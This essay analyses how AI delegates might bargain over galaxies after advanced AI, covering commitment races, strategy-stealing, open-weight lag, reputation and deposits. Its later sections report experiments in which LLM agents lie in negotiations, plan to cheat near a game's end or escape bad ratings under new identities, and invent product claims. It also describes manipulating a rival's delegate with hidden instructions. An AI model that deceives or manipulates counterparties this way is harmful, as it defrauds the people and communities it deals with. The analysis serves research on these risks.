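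Claims that people make on Earth might not survive until anyone reaches the stars. *On owning galaxies* argues that property depends on power, and that a superintelligent AI would have no reason to respect entries in a government database. Even if it respected them in name, it could find a way to get humans to sign everything away. In a reply, the writer Scott Alexander says property could survive, as one of many possible outcomes. AI systems might keep following the rules their companies gave them, and the people in charge would mostly be rich and want to keep the existing order. The argument that property won't survive is most convincing for owners who have no AI of comparable ability on their side, which would be B's position if its delegate fell far behind A's.

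Shares that start equal can also become unequal through trade. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for shares in state companies. According to Moorhouse, most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums, because they were struggling with very high inflation and didn't know how share markets worked. Moorhouse gives no figures for how many people sold. A small number of insiders ended up with most of the wealth, but the vouchers were only one cause. In 1995, the government also let a few banks acquire large stakes in oil and metals companies through the loans-for-shares auctions.

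The same could happen to a community that misjudged the value of distant galaxies. Suppose A and B start with 50 units each, and B's delegate sells half of B's units to A for a tenth of what they are worth. B then has the equivalent of 27.5 units and A has 72.5. That one sale reduces B's share more than a two-point edge does in 16 doublings under the proportional split.

*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* uses the voucher example to criticise AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommended plan in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In the plan's epilogue, people can sell their claims on galaxies, which lets buyers turn wealth from before advanced AI into permanent ownership of space. The critic would ban any sale of these claims, as many countries ban the sale of organs.

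A ban would protect B from a terrible sale, but it would also block some of the best trades. A community satisfied with one galaxy loses nothing by selling the others, and it might get something it values much more. Moorhouse suggests a limit instead, such as barring anyone from staking more than 10% of their eventual claim in early deals. B could then lose at most 5 of its 50 units this way. The limit would have to be set in the founding agreement, before trading starts, so a manipulated delegate could still give it away there.

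### Racing to commit first

A community may also be able to get a large share by making a demand it cannot withdraw. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose only by the consequences they expect and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if giving in is the best choice it has left. Whoever commits first can therefore get much more of whatever is being divided.

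In Moorhouse's example, suppose A makes it impossible for itself to accept less than 9,800 units. If B learns of this before committing itself, B does better to take the remaining 200 units than a gamble worth 100, so A gets 98% even though its delegate is no better than B's.

If both sides commit without knowing what the other has done, they may both lose. When A can't accept less than 52% and B can't accept less than 50%, no agreement is possible and each is left with the gamble, even though their demands exceed the 10,000 available units by only 200.

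Even a sincere attempt to be fair could end this way. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that have each committed to punishing unreasonable demands. One judges demands by the Nash solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. If A really had an 80% chance of winning in Moorhouse's example, the Nash solution would entitle A to about 7,850 units, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would entitle B to about 2,600. Together they would demand 10,450 units when only 10,000 exist, and each would consider the other's demand unreasonable.

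Kokotajlo argues that even very capable agents who foresee the danger of a commitment race could fall into one, because the advantage of committing early pushes them to commit before they have thought enough. People rarely get into such races today, but an AI system might be able to bind itself just by changing its own code, and others could more easily believe the commitment if they could inspect that code. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races will be a big problem.

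*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that superintelligent AI could avoid commitment races, but its author later found a possibly fatal flaw in the argument. The paper's surviving proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster. That would be enough for both of the clashes above, but it would not help B if A had committed to 98% first. The communities could also agree that no commitment becomes binding until some time after it is announced, so that both sides could withdraw demands that clash. They would have to agree on this before either made a commitment, and they might then race to be the last to withdraw.

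### Early deals and untested delegates

Moorhouse argues that the powers should reach an agreement as soon as they can. If both sides are rational, neither can expect the odds to move in a particular direction, but new information will tend to move them away from even. The surplus is largest when the odds are even, so on average it shrinks with time. If the odds go from 50/50 to 90/10 in either side's favour, the surplus falls from 9,800 units to 6,016.

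The loss from a short delay is smaller than that 39% drop, because the powers can still make a deal at the new odds. If they then divide the surplus equally, the leader gets about 6,990 units and the other side about 3,010. Before they know who will lead, each would value this prospect the same as a guaranteed 4,590 units, only 8% less than an even split. Waiting until one side has a 99% chance is much worse, because that value falls to about 2,050 units.

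B could use a short delay to test its delegate. In this example, waiting until the odds reach 90/10 is worthwhile for B if the tests eliminate a risk of more than about 2% that the delegate would sign for 100 units. But B cannot control how fast the odds change, and A might gain a decisive advantage before B finishes the tests.

Moorhouse also thinks early deals are fairer. In *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a summary of the paper, he writes that deals made in ignorance of the future tend to "reflect mutual benefit rather than bargaining power." The idea comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who showed that rational people would choose arrangements that maximise a weighted sum of everyone's welfare if they didn't know their future place in society. Once people know who is stronger, the stronger side can demand more because it would do better without a deal.

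Not knowing who would win gives both sides equal fallbacks, but their delegates may still differ in bargaining skill. At even odds, B could get anything from 100 to 9,900 units, depending on how well its delegate bargains. If A already had a 99% chance of winning, B could get at most 880. B can therefore gain much more from an early deal, but that is also when a manipulative opponent can take the most.

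The trailing side may also have to accept a smaller share to get an early deal. Moorhouse notes that a power already in the lead has a reason to hold out, because its fallback is likely to improve. The other side can offer it a larger share to settle now, and both can still benefit. But if B's delegate returned with a 35% share, B might not be able to tell whether this was a sensible concession for an early agreement or the result of manipulation.

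Early delegates may also make more mistakes. The strongest models in Liang and Xu's experiments avoided contracts that would leave them worse off, but they could calculate exactly what each contract was worth. A delegate negotiating a founding agreement would have to estimate the outcome of a contest that had never happened, and could not practice on real cases beforehand.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about who governs space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. Moorhouse also suggests fixed terms, clauses that void badly judged deals, and tests of whether the parties understand what they are signing. Delay is safer for B only if A cannot pull far ahead in the meantime.

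In a comment on Moorhouse's summary, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests agreeing on general principles early and leaving the details to wiser negotiators later. The communities could, for example, agree only that each gets at least 45%. People could check a rule that short without relying on their delegates' judgement. The communities would still have to specify what the 45% is a share of. If it were a share of the number of stars, A could take the bright ones and leave B with dim ones that produce a thousandth as much energy.

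## Would the weaker side catch up in time?

If the communities agree only on general principles at the start and leave most resources to later bargains, B has time to improve its delegate. It could study how A's delegate bargains, give its own better software, or switch to the model A uses. But A might keep whatever it had won by then, so B's final share depends on how quickly it catches up.

### Copying the leader

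The main argument for expecting B to keep up rests on the strategy-stealing assumption. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, describes a contest between humans and AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. If those systems control 1% of the world's resources, humans might hope to end up with 99% of the universe. This requires that for every strategy the AI systems use to gain influence, an equally large group of humans has a similar strategy that works about as well. The influence must also be flexible enough for people to decide later how to use it, since they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

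If the assumption held for communities A and B and they started with equal holdings, they would stay roughly equal. The assumption is most plausible for ordinary ways of getting richer. Christiano points out that an AI loyal to its owners can make money exactly as a disloyal one does and pay it into a different account.

The argument comes from a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and receives a share of a fixed total. The shares can depend on facts that nobody knows in advance, but the rules treat all players alike.

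Suppose one coalition has three quarters of the players and knows how the remaining quarter chooses its actions. The large coalition can split into three groups of the small coalition's size and have each group independently choose its actions the way the small coalition does. All four groups then have the same expected share, so the small coalition can expect no more than a quarter. In general, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k.

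This protects only coalitions with at least half of the players. Taylor also proves that a smaller coalition may get almost nothing. In Taylor's example, each player picks one of many actions, and those who picked the most popular one divide everything. A majority can secretly agree on a random action that outsiders are unlikely to guess. If A and B each control half of the players, each can secure half of the total. Once A controls 52%, it can still secure half, but B no longer has a guaranteed share under the theorem.

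Even a majority can't always secure a share in proportion to its size. Suppose five players have a dollar each and choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more popular colour loses their dollar, and the others divide all five dollars equally. Two partners who choose different colours always get at least $2.50 between them, so the other three can't get more than half the money.

Real contests also differ from these games because the best action depends on a player's circumstances, such as its location. Taylor notes that B would therefore have to copy how A chooses a plan to suit its circumstances. It isn't obvious how B could work that out by watching A.

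### Advantages that B cannot copy

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and concludes that it isn't really true but is close enough to the truth to act on. In a poll attached to the essay, 23 people estimated the probability that this conclusion was right, and the median estimate was 28%.

Christiano worries most that some values may be hard to give to an AI. If people could build very capable AI systems but could only make them pursue paperclips, building one would be a good strategy for someone who wanted paperclips and a bad one for everyone else. A milder version could favour A over B. Suppose A wants as many copies as possible of one precisely defined happy mind, while B wants a varied civilisation whose members decide for themselves how to live. A can write its goal down and check its delegate's work by counting. B's delegate has to keep asking people what they would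 want, and B may find it hard to tell how well it has served them.

Christiano sees a similar problem with institutions. If large organisations work much better when they pursue short-term metrics, society could end up optimising some version of those metrics, even if most people care about other things. He is less worried here because companies and bureaucracies still depend heavily on the people who run and own them.

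B's reliance on its members gives A another target for manipulation. If the delegate's goal is to do whatever the members want, A can change what they want without having to manipulate the delegate. B could protect its members by strictly controlling their contact with outsiders, but many people would hate to live that way.

Some ideas may also spread more easily than others. Christiano's example is that it might be easier to convert people to a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to a more subtle set of values. A community with a catchy ideology could grow by persuasion, while a rival with less catchy ideas could not copy the strategy. B could lose ground this way even if nobody fooled its delegate.

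Threats can be just as hard to copy. Suppose 99% of agents have one set of values and 1% have another, and the small group threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The large group has no equivalent threat. Christiano is unsure how serious this problem is, but thinks it could be big.

Communities may also differ in how much they spend on the present. If AI systems control 1% of resources and invest everything in the future, while humans invest only a tenth of what they have, the AI systems end up with about 9% of the influence over the future. Much smaller differences would matter to A and B. If they start equal and A invests everything while B spends 8% on the needs of its living members, A has 52% of what remains.

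### Objections from Wei Dai

Christiano expected a difference in spending to give the AI systems only a one-time advantage, after which shares would stay constant again. In the comments on the essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai called this "too glib", because even a one-time advantage could deprive humanity of much of the future's potential value. Christiano replied that he was also worried about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future. He worried most that some would give their resources to an AI with goals of its own because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

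Dai also doubted that an AI could both defer to its owners and keep up with a rival that didn't have to. Someone playing chess against a superhuman AI may know that the other side is getting better positions but be unable to stop it without letting an equally strong AI choose every move. Christiano answered that owners would not direct each move. They could tell the AI to gather resources useful for many purposes and to keep the owners in control of the results. If they expected a rival's resources to be more useful than their own, their AI could pursue the same kind.

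This answer works only if B gives its delegate a great deal of freedom. B would then have a more competitive delegate, but it would also lose more if A manipulated that delegate.

Dai suggested that a rival could also exploit copying. A's AI might look for a claim that B's AI cannot check with its owners and that, if true, would make A likely to win a future war. A's AI would act as if it believed the claim, wait for B's AI to copy the belief, and then propose a deal that greatly favoured A. As in Moorhouse's example of two great powers, the false belief could lead B's AI to accept a deal worth far less to B than refusing.

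Christiano replied that B's AI would use whatever procedure A's AI had used to find its strategy, rather than copy what A's AI did. B could avoid the trap this way only if it had an equally good procedure, which it may lack if its AI is weaker.

### What a fading edge leaves behind

The proportional split offers a way to check Dai's point about one-time advantages. At full strength, A's 52/48 edge adds 0.08 × ln 2 to the logarithm of A's odds per doubling of the combined holdings. Now suppose B slowly catches up, so that the edge halves every H doublings. The total effect of the edge is then the same as H / ln 2 doublings at full strength, which gives

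final ln(odds) ≈ 0.08 × H

| Doublings for the edge to halve | A's final share | B's loss compared with an equal share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 4% |
| 5 | 60% | 20% |
| 10 | 69% | 38% |
| 20 | 83% | 66% |
| Never halves | 99.8% after 115 doublings | over 99% |

A temporary edge therefore has a lasting but limited effect. If the edge halves every 20 doublings, A's delegate is less than a tenth of a percentage point better after 90 doublings, but by then B has lost about two thirds of what an equal share would have given it. Half of the total shift in the logarithm of the odds happens before the edge first halves, so B gains most by catching up early.

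The shift is smaller if bargains produce only part of the growth. If a fifth of growth comes from bargains and the edge halves every 20 doublings, A ends with about 58% instead of 83%.

Once the edge has gone, whether B recovers depends on the split. Under the proportional split, the shares stay the same. With a fixed, equal split, A's lead soon disappears. But if wealth improves a community's terms strongly enough, the lead keeps growing even with no difference between the delegates. With c at 1.1 in the earlier model of wealth and bargaining terms, a community that held 60% when its edge disappeared would reach 90% after about 25 more doublings.

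How much the communities grow while B catches up matters more than how many years B needs. If A's edge halves every year and the combined holdings double every 20 years, A ends with 50.1% of them. If AI-run industry instead doubles the holdings every month, the edge takes 12 doublings to halve and A ends with 72%. Faster growth would not hurt B if it sped up the improvement of B's delegate by the same factor.

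### How quickly weaker agents catch up today

The experiments in *PieArena* give some reason to expect quick gains from simple improvements. Zhu, Cui and colleagues left each model unchanged but added supporting software, often called scaffolding, that tracked what the other side seemed to want and planned goals and tactics for each round.

Weaker models gained much more from the software than the best ones. When contracts had several terms and every model had the software, ERNIE-4.5 rose from 12th to 7th of the 13 models and Grok-3-mini from 11th to 8th. In a separate job negotiation between two copies of the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 75% of the greatest possible joint surplus without the software and 86% with it. GPT-5 went from 96% to 97%, so the gap between the two models fell from 21 percentage points to 11.

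GPT-5 had little room to improve in the second test because it was already close to the maximum. That test measured how much value two copies could create together, and there is no similar limit on how far one agent can outdo another in dividing that value. GPT-5 still did well with the software when only the price was negotiable, although its lead shrank. Better planning may also do little for an agent that is easy to fool.

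B could also copy a better model outright if the model's developer let anyone download the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Open-weight models are usually somewhat behind the best closed ones, which people can use only through the company that runs them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the delay with an index of general capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

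Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the lag on its own index has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers may have trained some open models to do well on the public tests, so those tests might understate how far behind B would be in a new kind of negotiation. Raschka also notes that companies may reach the same scores earlier with models they haven't released.

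The lag of a few months has not disappeared over time. In Raschka's comparison, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. If B is always three months behind, its delegate keeps improving but never catches up.

Whether A's edge then fades depends on how delegates improve. Under the *PieArena* rule, a constant three-month delay leaves the split unchanged if both delegates gain the same amount of skill every year. But if delegates gradually run out of mistakes to fix, the gap between them shrinks. For example, if every delegate's losses to manipulation halve each year, the gap between a new delegate and one three months older halves each year too.

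### Renting the same delegate as a rival

B may not have to wait for an open-weight copy, because companies often sell the same closed model to everyone. If A and B used identical delegates and gave them equally good instructions, the *PieArena* rule would predict an equal split, apart from any advantage from role or speaking order.

B would have to trust the supplier, though. A company allied with A might keep its best model for A, cut off B's access during the talks, or train B's model to favour A. It might also be able to read what B told the delegate, including B's walk-away value.

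B might therefore do better with a weaker, open-weight model run on its own machines. Suppose B would get 48% of the surplus on average with that model. With the rented model, B would get half, unless the model leaked B's walk-away value, in which case A would take everything. The rented model would then be better on average only if the chance of a leak were below 4%. A community with satiable values might accept a much larger average loss to avoid that risk in a single bargain over most of what it will ever own.

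### What could keep B behind

B won't look for a better delegate until it knows it is losing, and most people who had weaker agents in Project Deal didn't seem to notice. Suppose A keeps its full edge for 20 doublings because B sees nothing wrong, and the edge then halves every 5 doublings. Under the proportional split, A ends with about 82%. If B had started to catch up at once, A would have ended with 60%.

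Moral limits could keep B from catching up even if it knew exactly what A was doing. Christiano accepts that agents without scruples about how they get resources could pull ahead. Dai imagines a rival that deliberately uses methods involving great suffering so that others will refuse to copy them, though Christiano is unsure whether this is possible.

Honesty may be less of a handicap in bargaining than it seems. Zhu, Cui and colleagues estimated lying rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5.2. The rates for xAI's models were in the single digits or low double digits, yet one of them, Grok-4.1-Fast, ranked second overall. B's delegate could also stay honest and still ignore A's lies, by refusing to act on any claim it couldn't check.

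In experiments by Liang and Xu and by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, mostly weaker models signed losing contracts or overpaid after revealing their budgets, which suggests that stronger models are harder to exploit in simple ways. These tests provide little evidence about how a stronger delegate would fare against an attacker that has improved just as much. A's attacks could keep working at the same rate in that case.

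A may also find new attacks sooner than B can find the flaws in its own delegate. Finding flaws in an AI agent is somewhat like finding flaws in other software, and open-weight models seem to lag further behind in computer security than in general ability. Barry puts GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's security index, six to seven months behind in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

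An open-weight delegate would also put B at a disadvantage because A could download the same model. A could try millions of messages on its own copy and use only the ones that worked, without B seeing the failed attempts. If B modified the model and kept its version secret, A would have to test more of its messages in real talks, where B could notice. But some attacks developed on the original would probably still work on B's version.

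Suppose A finds a new flaw in B's delegate every year, and B needs three months to discover and repair it. If A wins 58% of the surplus while a flaw is open and 50% the rest of the time, its average share is 52%. A's edge lasts as long as A keeps finding new flaws, even if B's delegate improves every year. If B needed only one month to discover and repair each flaw, A's average share would fall to about 50.7%.

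## Would reputation restrain a community that exploits others?

If A keeps exploiting flaws in B's delegate, B can repair them and also tell other communities what A did. Those communities may refuse to deal with A or check its messages more carefully. A then has to weigh what each exploit earns against the business it could lose.

That threat works only against a community that has done something wrong. A may be ahead simply because its delegate is hard to manipulate, which gives nobody a reason to punish it. Suppose a third community, D, tries to manipulate every delegate it meets. It wins 54% of the surplus from B but only 50% from A, whose delegate ignores the attacks. A then wins 50 units from D for every 46 that B wins. That is almost the same as the 52 to 48 ratio in the main example, so A pulls ahead of B about as fast, even if the two never bargain with each other.

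B would still benefit if others punished D. If D stopped manipulating others, A's advantage would disappear too, because being hard to manipulate helps only when someone tries it. Reputation could not remove an advantage that comes from honest negotiating skill.

### How likely detection has to be

Now suppose A is the one cheating. A deals with the same communities every round and gains 0.5 units per round from dealing honestly. Cheating in a round earns it an extra 0.05 units. The others find out with probability q, and if they do, they never deal with A again. A values each round at 95% of the one before.

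If the others catch A, it loses 0.5 units in every later round. Those losses are worth 0.5 × (0.95 + 0.95² + ...) = 9.5 units today. Cheating stops paying once q × 9.5 is at least 0.05, so a detection chance of about 0.5% is enough. In general, if g is the gain from cheating, v the value of an honest round and δ the weight on the next round, deterrence requires

q ≥ (g / v) × (1 − δ) / δ

The condition is the same whether A plans to cheat once or in every round until someone catches it.

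| Situation | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|
| The example above | 0.5% |
| Cheating gains only 0.02, turning an equal split into 52/48 | 0.2% |
| A values the next round at only half of this one | 10% |
| Exclusion costs A a tenth of its later business | 5% |
| Exclusion costs A a hundredth of its later business | 53% |
| One cheat gains 5 units, as much as ten honest rounds | 53% |
| One cheat gains more than 9.5 units | no chance is high enough |

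### Exploitation too small to prove

Even a small chance of being caught would be enough to deter A, but the actual chance could be smaller still. B can't learn much from its own results, since people with weaker agents often don't notice their disadvantage and the results of single negotiations vary by far more than two points. Someone would have to find the attack, such as an instruction hidden in a message. If A instead lied about a secret weapons programme, there might be no evidence to find for centuries.

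The communities could accept weaker evidence, but they would then punish innocent parties. If an honest community had a 1% chance per round of being falsely accused and permanently excluded, the value of its future dealings would fall from 10 units to 8.4.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, study this problem in a simulated market where language models write product listings. The platform never learns which claims are true and sees only complaints, some of which satisfied buyers make by mistake. Honest sellers lost 9% of their sales when the platform strongly penalized every complaint, but lost none when it ignored complaints below a threshold.

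But a threshold also leaves room for a careful cheat. Yang and colleagues calculate that a perfectly rational seller could invent just enough to stay below it and never be penalized. The harm was small in their standard case, at 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, and rose to 0.125 when mistaken complaints were four times as common. A two-point edge could persist in the same way, because rules loose enough to allow for bad luck would also allow slight exploitation.

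A good reputation can make cheating harder to detect. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers check a trusted seller's claims less, which makes a misled buyer up to 4.6 times less likely to complain. If an unknown community had a 1% chance of being caught, a fully trusted one would have about a 0.2% chance, too low to deter it in the example above. Their rule therefore penalises trusted sellers more heavily for the same number of complaints. The figure of 4.6 comes from their assumptions about buyers, not from measurements.

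### When the others still need the cheat

Even after proving that A cheated, B may not want to stop dealing with A. B gets 0.45 units from a round in which A cheats and nothing from a round in which they don't deal. Unless B can find another partner, B does better by continuing to deal with A. If A expects this, the threat of exclusion won't deter it from cheating.

Reputation would restrain A most while the communities were still roughly equal. A can lose a lot if it starts with half of all resources and the rest refuse to trade with it. As A grows, the others have fewer partners to turn to, and once it has 90%, they probably need its business more than it needs theirs. Reputation could still restrain A at that point if the smaller communities were able to refuse together.

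A milder punishment is easier to carry out. B could keep trading but insist on better terms for a while, or accept only offers that it can check without listening to A's arguments. But the less a punishment harms A, the more likely detection must be to deter A, as the table shows.

### When there is no next time

Reputation is least likely to prevent cheating in a founding agreement. With the numbers above, even certain detection would not deter a community from cheating if it gained more than it would from 19 rounds of honest dealing. If the agreement divides most of the reachable stars, later dealings may never be worth enough to outweigh that gain.

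*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, a 2025 paper on markets for expert services, studies AI buyers and sellers that meet only once. In these markets, as in car repair, the seller knows what the buyer needs and the buyer doesn't. The sellers always cheated unless their instructions made them care about others, and the buyers didn't trust them. Only a rule that made sellers liable for solving the buyer's problem fixed the market.

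A known end date can remove the incentive to protect a reputation, just as a single meeting does. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, explain this using a 16-round market. A selfish seller has no reason to be honest in round 16. Buyers expect this, so honesty in round 15 can't earn the seller any trust in round 16. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

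They then ran the market with GPT-5.1 playing both the buyers and the sellers. In some versions, buyers could recognise a seller who had treated them badly, though they couldn't see how that seller had treated others. Being able to recognise sellers had small, mixed effects on cheating and no consistent effect on total welfare. Buyers paid attention to prices and largely ignored sellers' incentives.

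The argument could also apply to communities in different groups of galaxies, because the expansion of the universe would eventually end their dealings with each other. But the argument assumes that everyone is certain the others are selfish and will reason this way, and a little doubt can change the result completely.

### A reputation for refusing to give way

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) models a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors. Each competitor gains 0.5 if it enters and the store gives way, and loses 0.5 if the store fights. The store loses 1 unit by fighting, so an ordinary store would give way to any single competitor. If everyone knows the store is ordinary and the series has a known end, every competitor enters.

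Now suppose competitors think there is a 10% chance that the store enjoys fighting. Even an ordinary store does better to fight early challengers, because giving way once would show that it doesn't enjoy fighting, and later competitors would enter. Competitors know this, so in a series of 100, the first 97 stay out. If the chance were only 1%, the first 94 would still stay out.

*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) develops the same idea in models with more detail about real firms. The reasoning could also support honesty, since a selfish community might deal fairly for a very long time if others thought it might be honest by nature and would stop trusting it after one proven lie.

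But a reputation could just as well help A exploit others. A might demand 60% of every surplus and let talks fail whenever someone refused. If the others thought A might really prefer no deal to a smaller share, most would accept, and A would rarely have to carry out the threat. A would gain from its reputation without deceiving anyone about the terms. When both sides have such a reputation to protect, Kreps and Wilson find that the result resembles a price war, in which each side accepts losses while waiting for the other to give up.

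In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) apply the idea to dividing a surplus. Each bargainer may be inflexible, meaning it will never accept less than a fixed demand. Flexible bargainers gain by pretending to be inflexible, so each holds out, waiting for the other to concede.

Suppose A and B each demand 60% and both discount the future at 5% a year. If A concedes, B gets 60% instead of the 40% it could have by conceding itself. B is willing to keep waiting only if A is likely enough to concede soon. The rate that makes B indifferent is

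(B's discount rate × what A offers B) / (the amount by which the demands exceed the whole) = (0.05 × 0.4) / 0.2 = 0.1 per year

B concedes at the same rate. The longer a bargainer holds out, the more likely it is to be truly inflexible. If B initially thinks A has a 10% chance of being inflexible, B becomes certain after about 23 years. If A initially thinks B has only a 1% chance of being inflexible, A needs about 46 years to become certain.

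Abreu and Gul prove that both sides must become certain at the same moment that the other is inflexible. B therefore has to concede immediately with a probability of 90%. If it doesn't concede, its reputation rises to match A's. A flexible A then gets 58% of the surplus on average and a flexible B gets 40%, even if they are equally skilled and patient. The rest is lost to delay. If each had only a 1% chance of being inflexible, both would get 40% on average and delay would waste about a fifth of the surplus.

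This could favour a delegate that is hard to manipulate. To an outsider, resisting tricks may look much like refusing to compromise, so a delegate that nobody has ever talked into a concession could seem more likely to be inflexible. If B's delegate has often given way, few will believe it when it says an offer is final.

The advantage depends on a real difference in how likely each side is to be inflexible. When those chances are close to zero on both sides and many different demands are possible, Abreu and Gul find that delay disappears and the split depends on how patient each side is. If A discounted the future at 4.8% a year and B at 5.2%, A would get 52% of the total.

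People do bluff in this way. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the theory in a laboratory with some bargainers who never changed their demands, and found that other participants imitated them.

### What lying earns in a single negotiation

The *PieArena* negotiations give some idea of how tempting dishonesty would be. Zhu and colleagues had a language model check each side's claims against both sides' private instructions and count the materially false ones. A model also rated how suitable each agent seemed for repeat business, judging by qualities such as integrity, reliability and willingness to return concessions. They compared both measures with each side's share of the surplus in 3,270 deals with several terms, adjusting for which models were bargaining.

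On average, agents that lied one standard deviation more than their opponents won 1.9 percentage points more of the surplus, and agents whose reputation score was one standard deviation higher than their opponent's won 1.8 points less. Each difference is about as large as A's edge.

These are associations, so lying may not have caused the better results. The judge also read the whole negotiation before rating reputation, and it may have given agents lower scores for bargaining hard. Not every successful agent scored badly. Of the 13 models, GPT-5 won the largest average share and had one of the two highest reputation scores.

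If lying did earn those 1.9 points, then by the formula a 0.2% chance of permanent exclusion would be enough to deter it. But the agents in *PieArena* faced no such risk, because nobody they bargained with later could see their scores. And the judge could identify lies only because it had both sides' private information, which a real counterpart would lack.

Lying was often more common when the two sides negotiated only a price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about one false claim for every two messages in price-only talks, compared with one for every four in talks over several terms. Zhu and colleagues suggest that haggling over a price relies on stories about costs, urgency and rival offers that the other side can't check. Claims about a community's military strength or its plans for a distant galaxy would be even harder to verify.

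### What a good record is worth to people

A good record earns human sellers money. In an experiment reported in *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006), an established seller offered matching batches of vintage postcards under his usual name and under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more under his usual name. But one or two bad ratings did not measurably reduce what they would pay a new seller.

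If A lost only 8% of the value of its later business along with its reputation, the chance of detection needed to deter it in the first example would rise from 0.5% to almost 7%. A seller who can start again under a new name may never lose more than that. A community could not hide so easily, but it could blame a dishonest delegate and send a new one. Reputation would therefore restrain it only if the others held the community itself responsible.

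Sellers also behave worse when they are about to leave. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Cabral and Hortaçsu in which negative feedback for eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left the site.

### AI agents that can see each other's record

Lei and colleagues tested whether AI sellers would exploit similar weaknesses. Copies of GPT-4o sold products to one another in a market with public ratings, and only the seller knew a product's real quality. When the researchers asked about the sellers' intentions, every seller planned to cheat near the end of the game, and 63% planned to escape a bad record by returning under a new identity.

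AI agents can also form lasting opinions of each other. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), five agents who could remember earlier games played 50 games of Avalon, which involves hidden roles and deception. Their notes called one player "subtle" 38 times, more often than they did any other player.

But being able to consult a record doesn't guarantee cooperation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four games in which everyone gains from cooperation but each player is tempted to cheat. The table shows the average payoff, scaled so that 0% is what players get if everyone cheats and 100% is what they get if everyone cooperates.

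| What the agents could do | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Play once | 7% |
| See a new partner's recent actions | 32% |
| See those actions and the records of the partner's earlier partners | 23% |
| Play repeatedly with the same partner | 59% |
| Let a mediator choose their actions | 70% |
| Agree on binding payments that depend on what each does | 80% |

The incentives were strong enough for reputation to have worked. In one of the games, the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cheats gains 1 point immediately but loses 1 point in each later round if later partners cheat in return, and there were four more rounds on average. But the models did not use the records well. Although they punished cheating, as deterrence requires, by cheating 80 to 100% of the time against partners who had cheated in the previous round, they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with newcomers,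 so a good record earned no reward.

The sellers in Yang and colleagues' market were slow to learn from punishment too. Under competitive pressure, they invented 63 to 80% of the features they added to listings, even when told to be honest. A lower rating reduced their sales, but this alone hardly changed their behaviour. They improved when software responded to a fall in the rating by telling them to reconsider their recent changes. When the software kept this reminder in place, the share of invented features fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that invented the most. A more capable delegate might connect the lower rating to its recent changes without help, but it might also conclude that it should cheat more carefully.

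### Deposits in place of reputation

A deposit can deter cheating even when the parties will never meet again. In another version of Lei and colleagues' market, sellers could back a claim about quality with a deposit that they would lose if a buyer proved the claim false. An honest sale of a good product earned $4, passing off a poor product as a good one earned $6, and the deposit was $8. A cheat who was challenged would lose $2 overall, so cheating earned no more than honesty on average once the chance of a challenge reached 25%.

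The deposits cut sales of misrepresented products from about 13% of all transactions to 3%, and benefited buyers and honest trade. They had much less effect when the researchers told sellers they were in a price war.

For a founding agreement, the deposit would have to be enormous. Suppose A could get 98% of everything by deceiving B's delegate and 50% by dealing honestly. If A values resources linearly, even the threat of losing all 98% would deter it only if the chance of the deception being proven was at least 49%. Someone would also need the power to seize those resources from a community that already controlled nearly everything.

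## Would the other communities combine against the leader?

No single community could collect a forfeited deposit from A once A was the largest, but several together might. With only two communities, B has no possible allies. If there are three or more, the smaller ones can jointly refuse A's terms, or take A's holdings by force if they are strong enough.

### What a third community changes

Suppose A holds 40 units and B and D hold 30 each. Communities that make a deal grow by 12% per round if all three take part, and by 10% if only two do. B and D can leave A out and trade with each other. Their growth then falls by two percentage points per round, and A's falls by twelve, to zero. After three rounds, A still has 40 units while B and D have about 80 between them, so A's share of the total has fallen from 40% to about a third.

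Force has a more definite limit than a boycott. If strength is proportional to resources, B and D are together stronger than A only while A has less than half of all resources. A boycott might also fail beyond that point, as Forethought's model of accelerating growth suggests.

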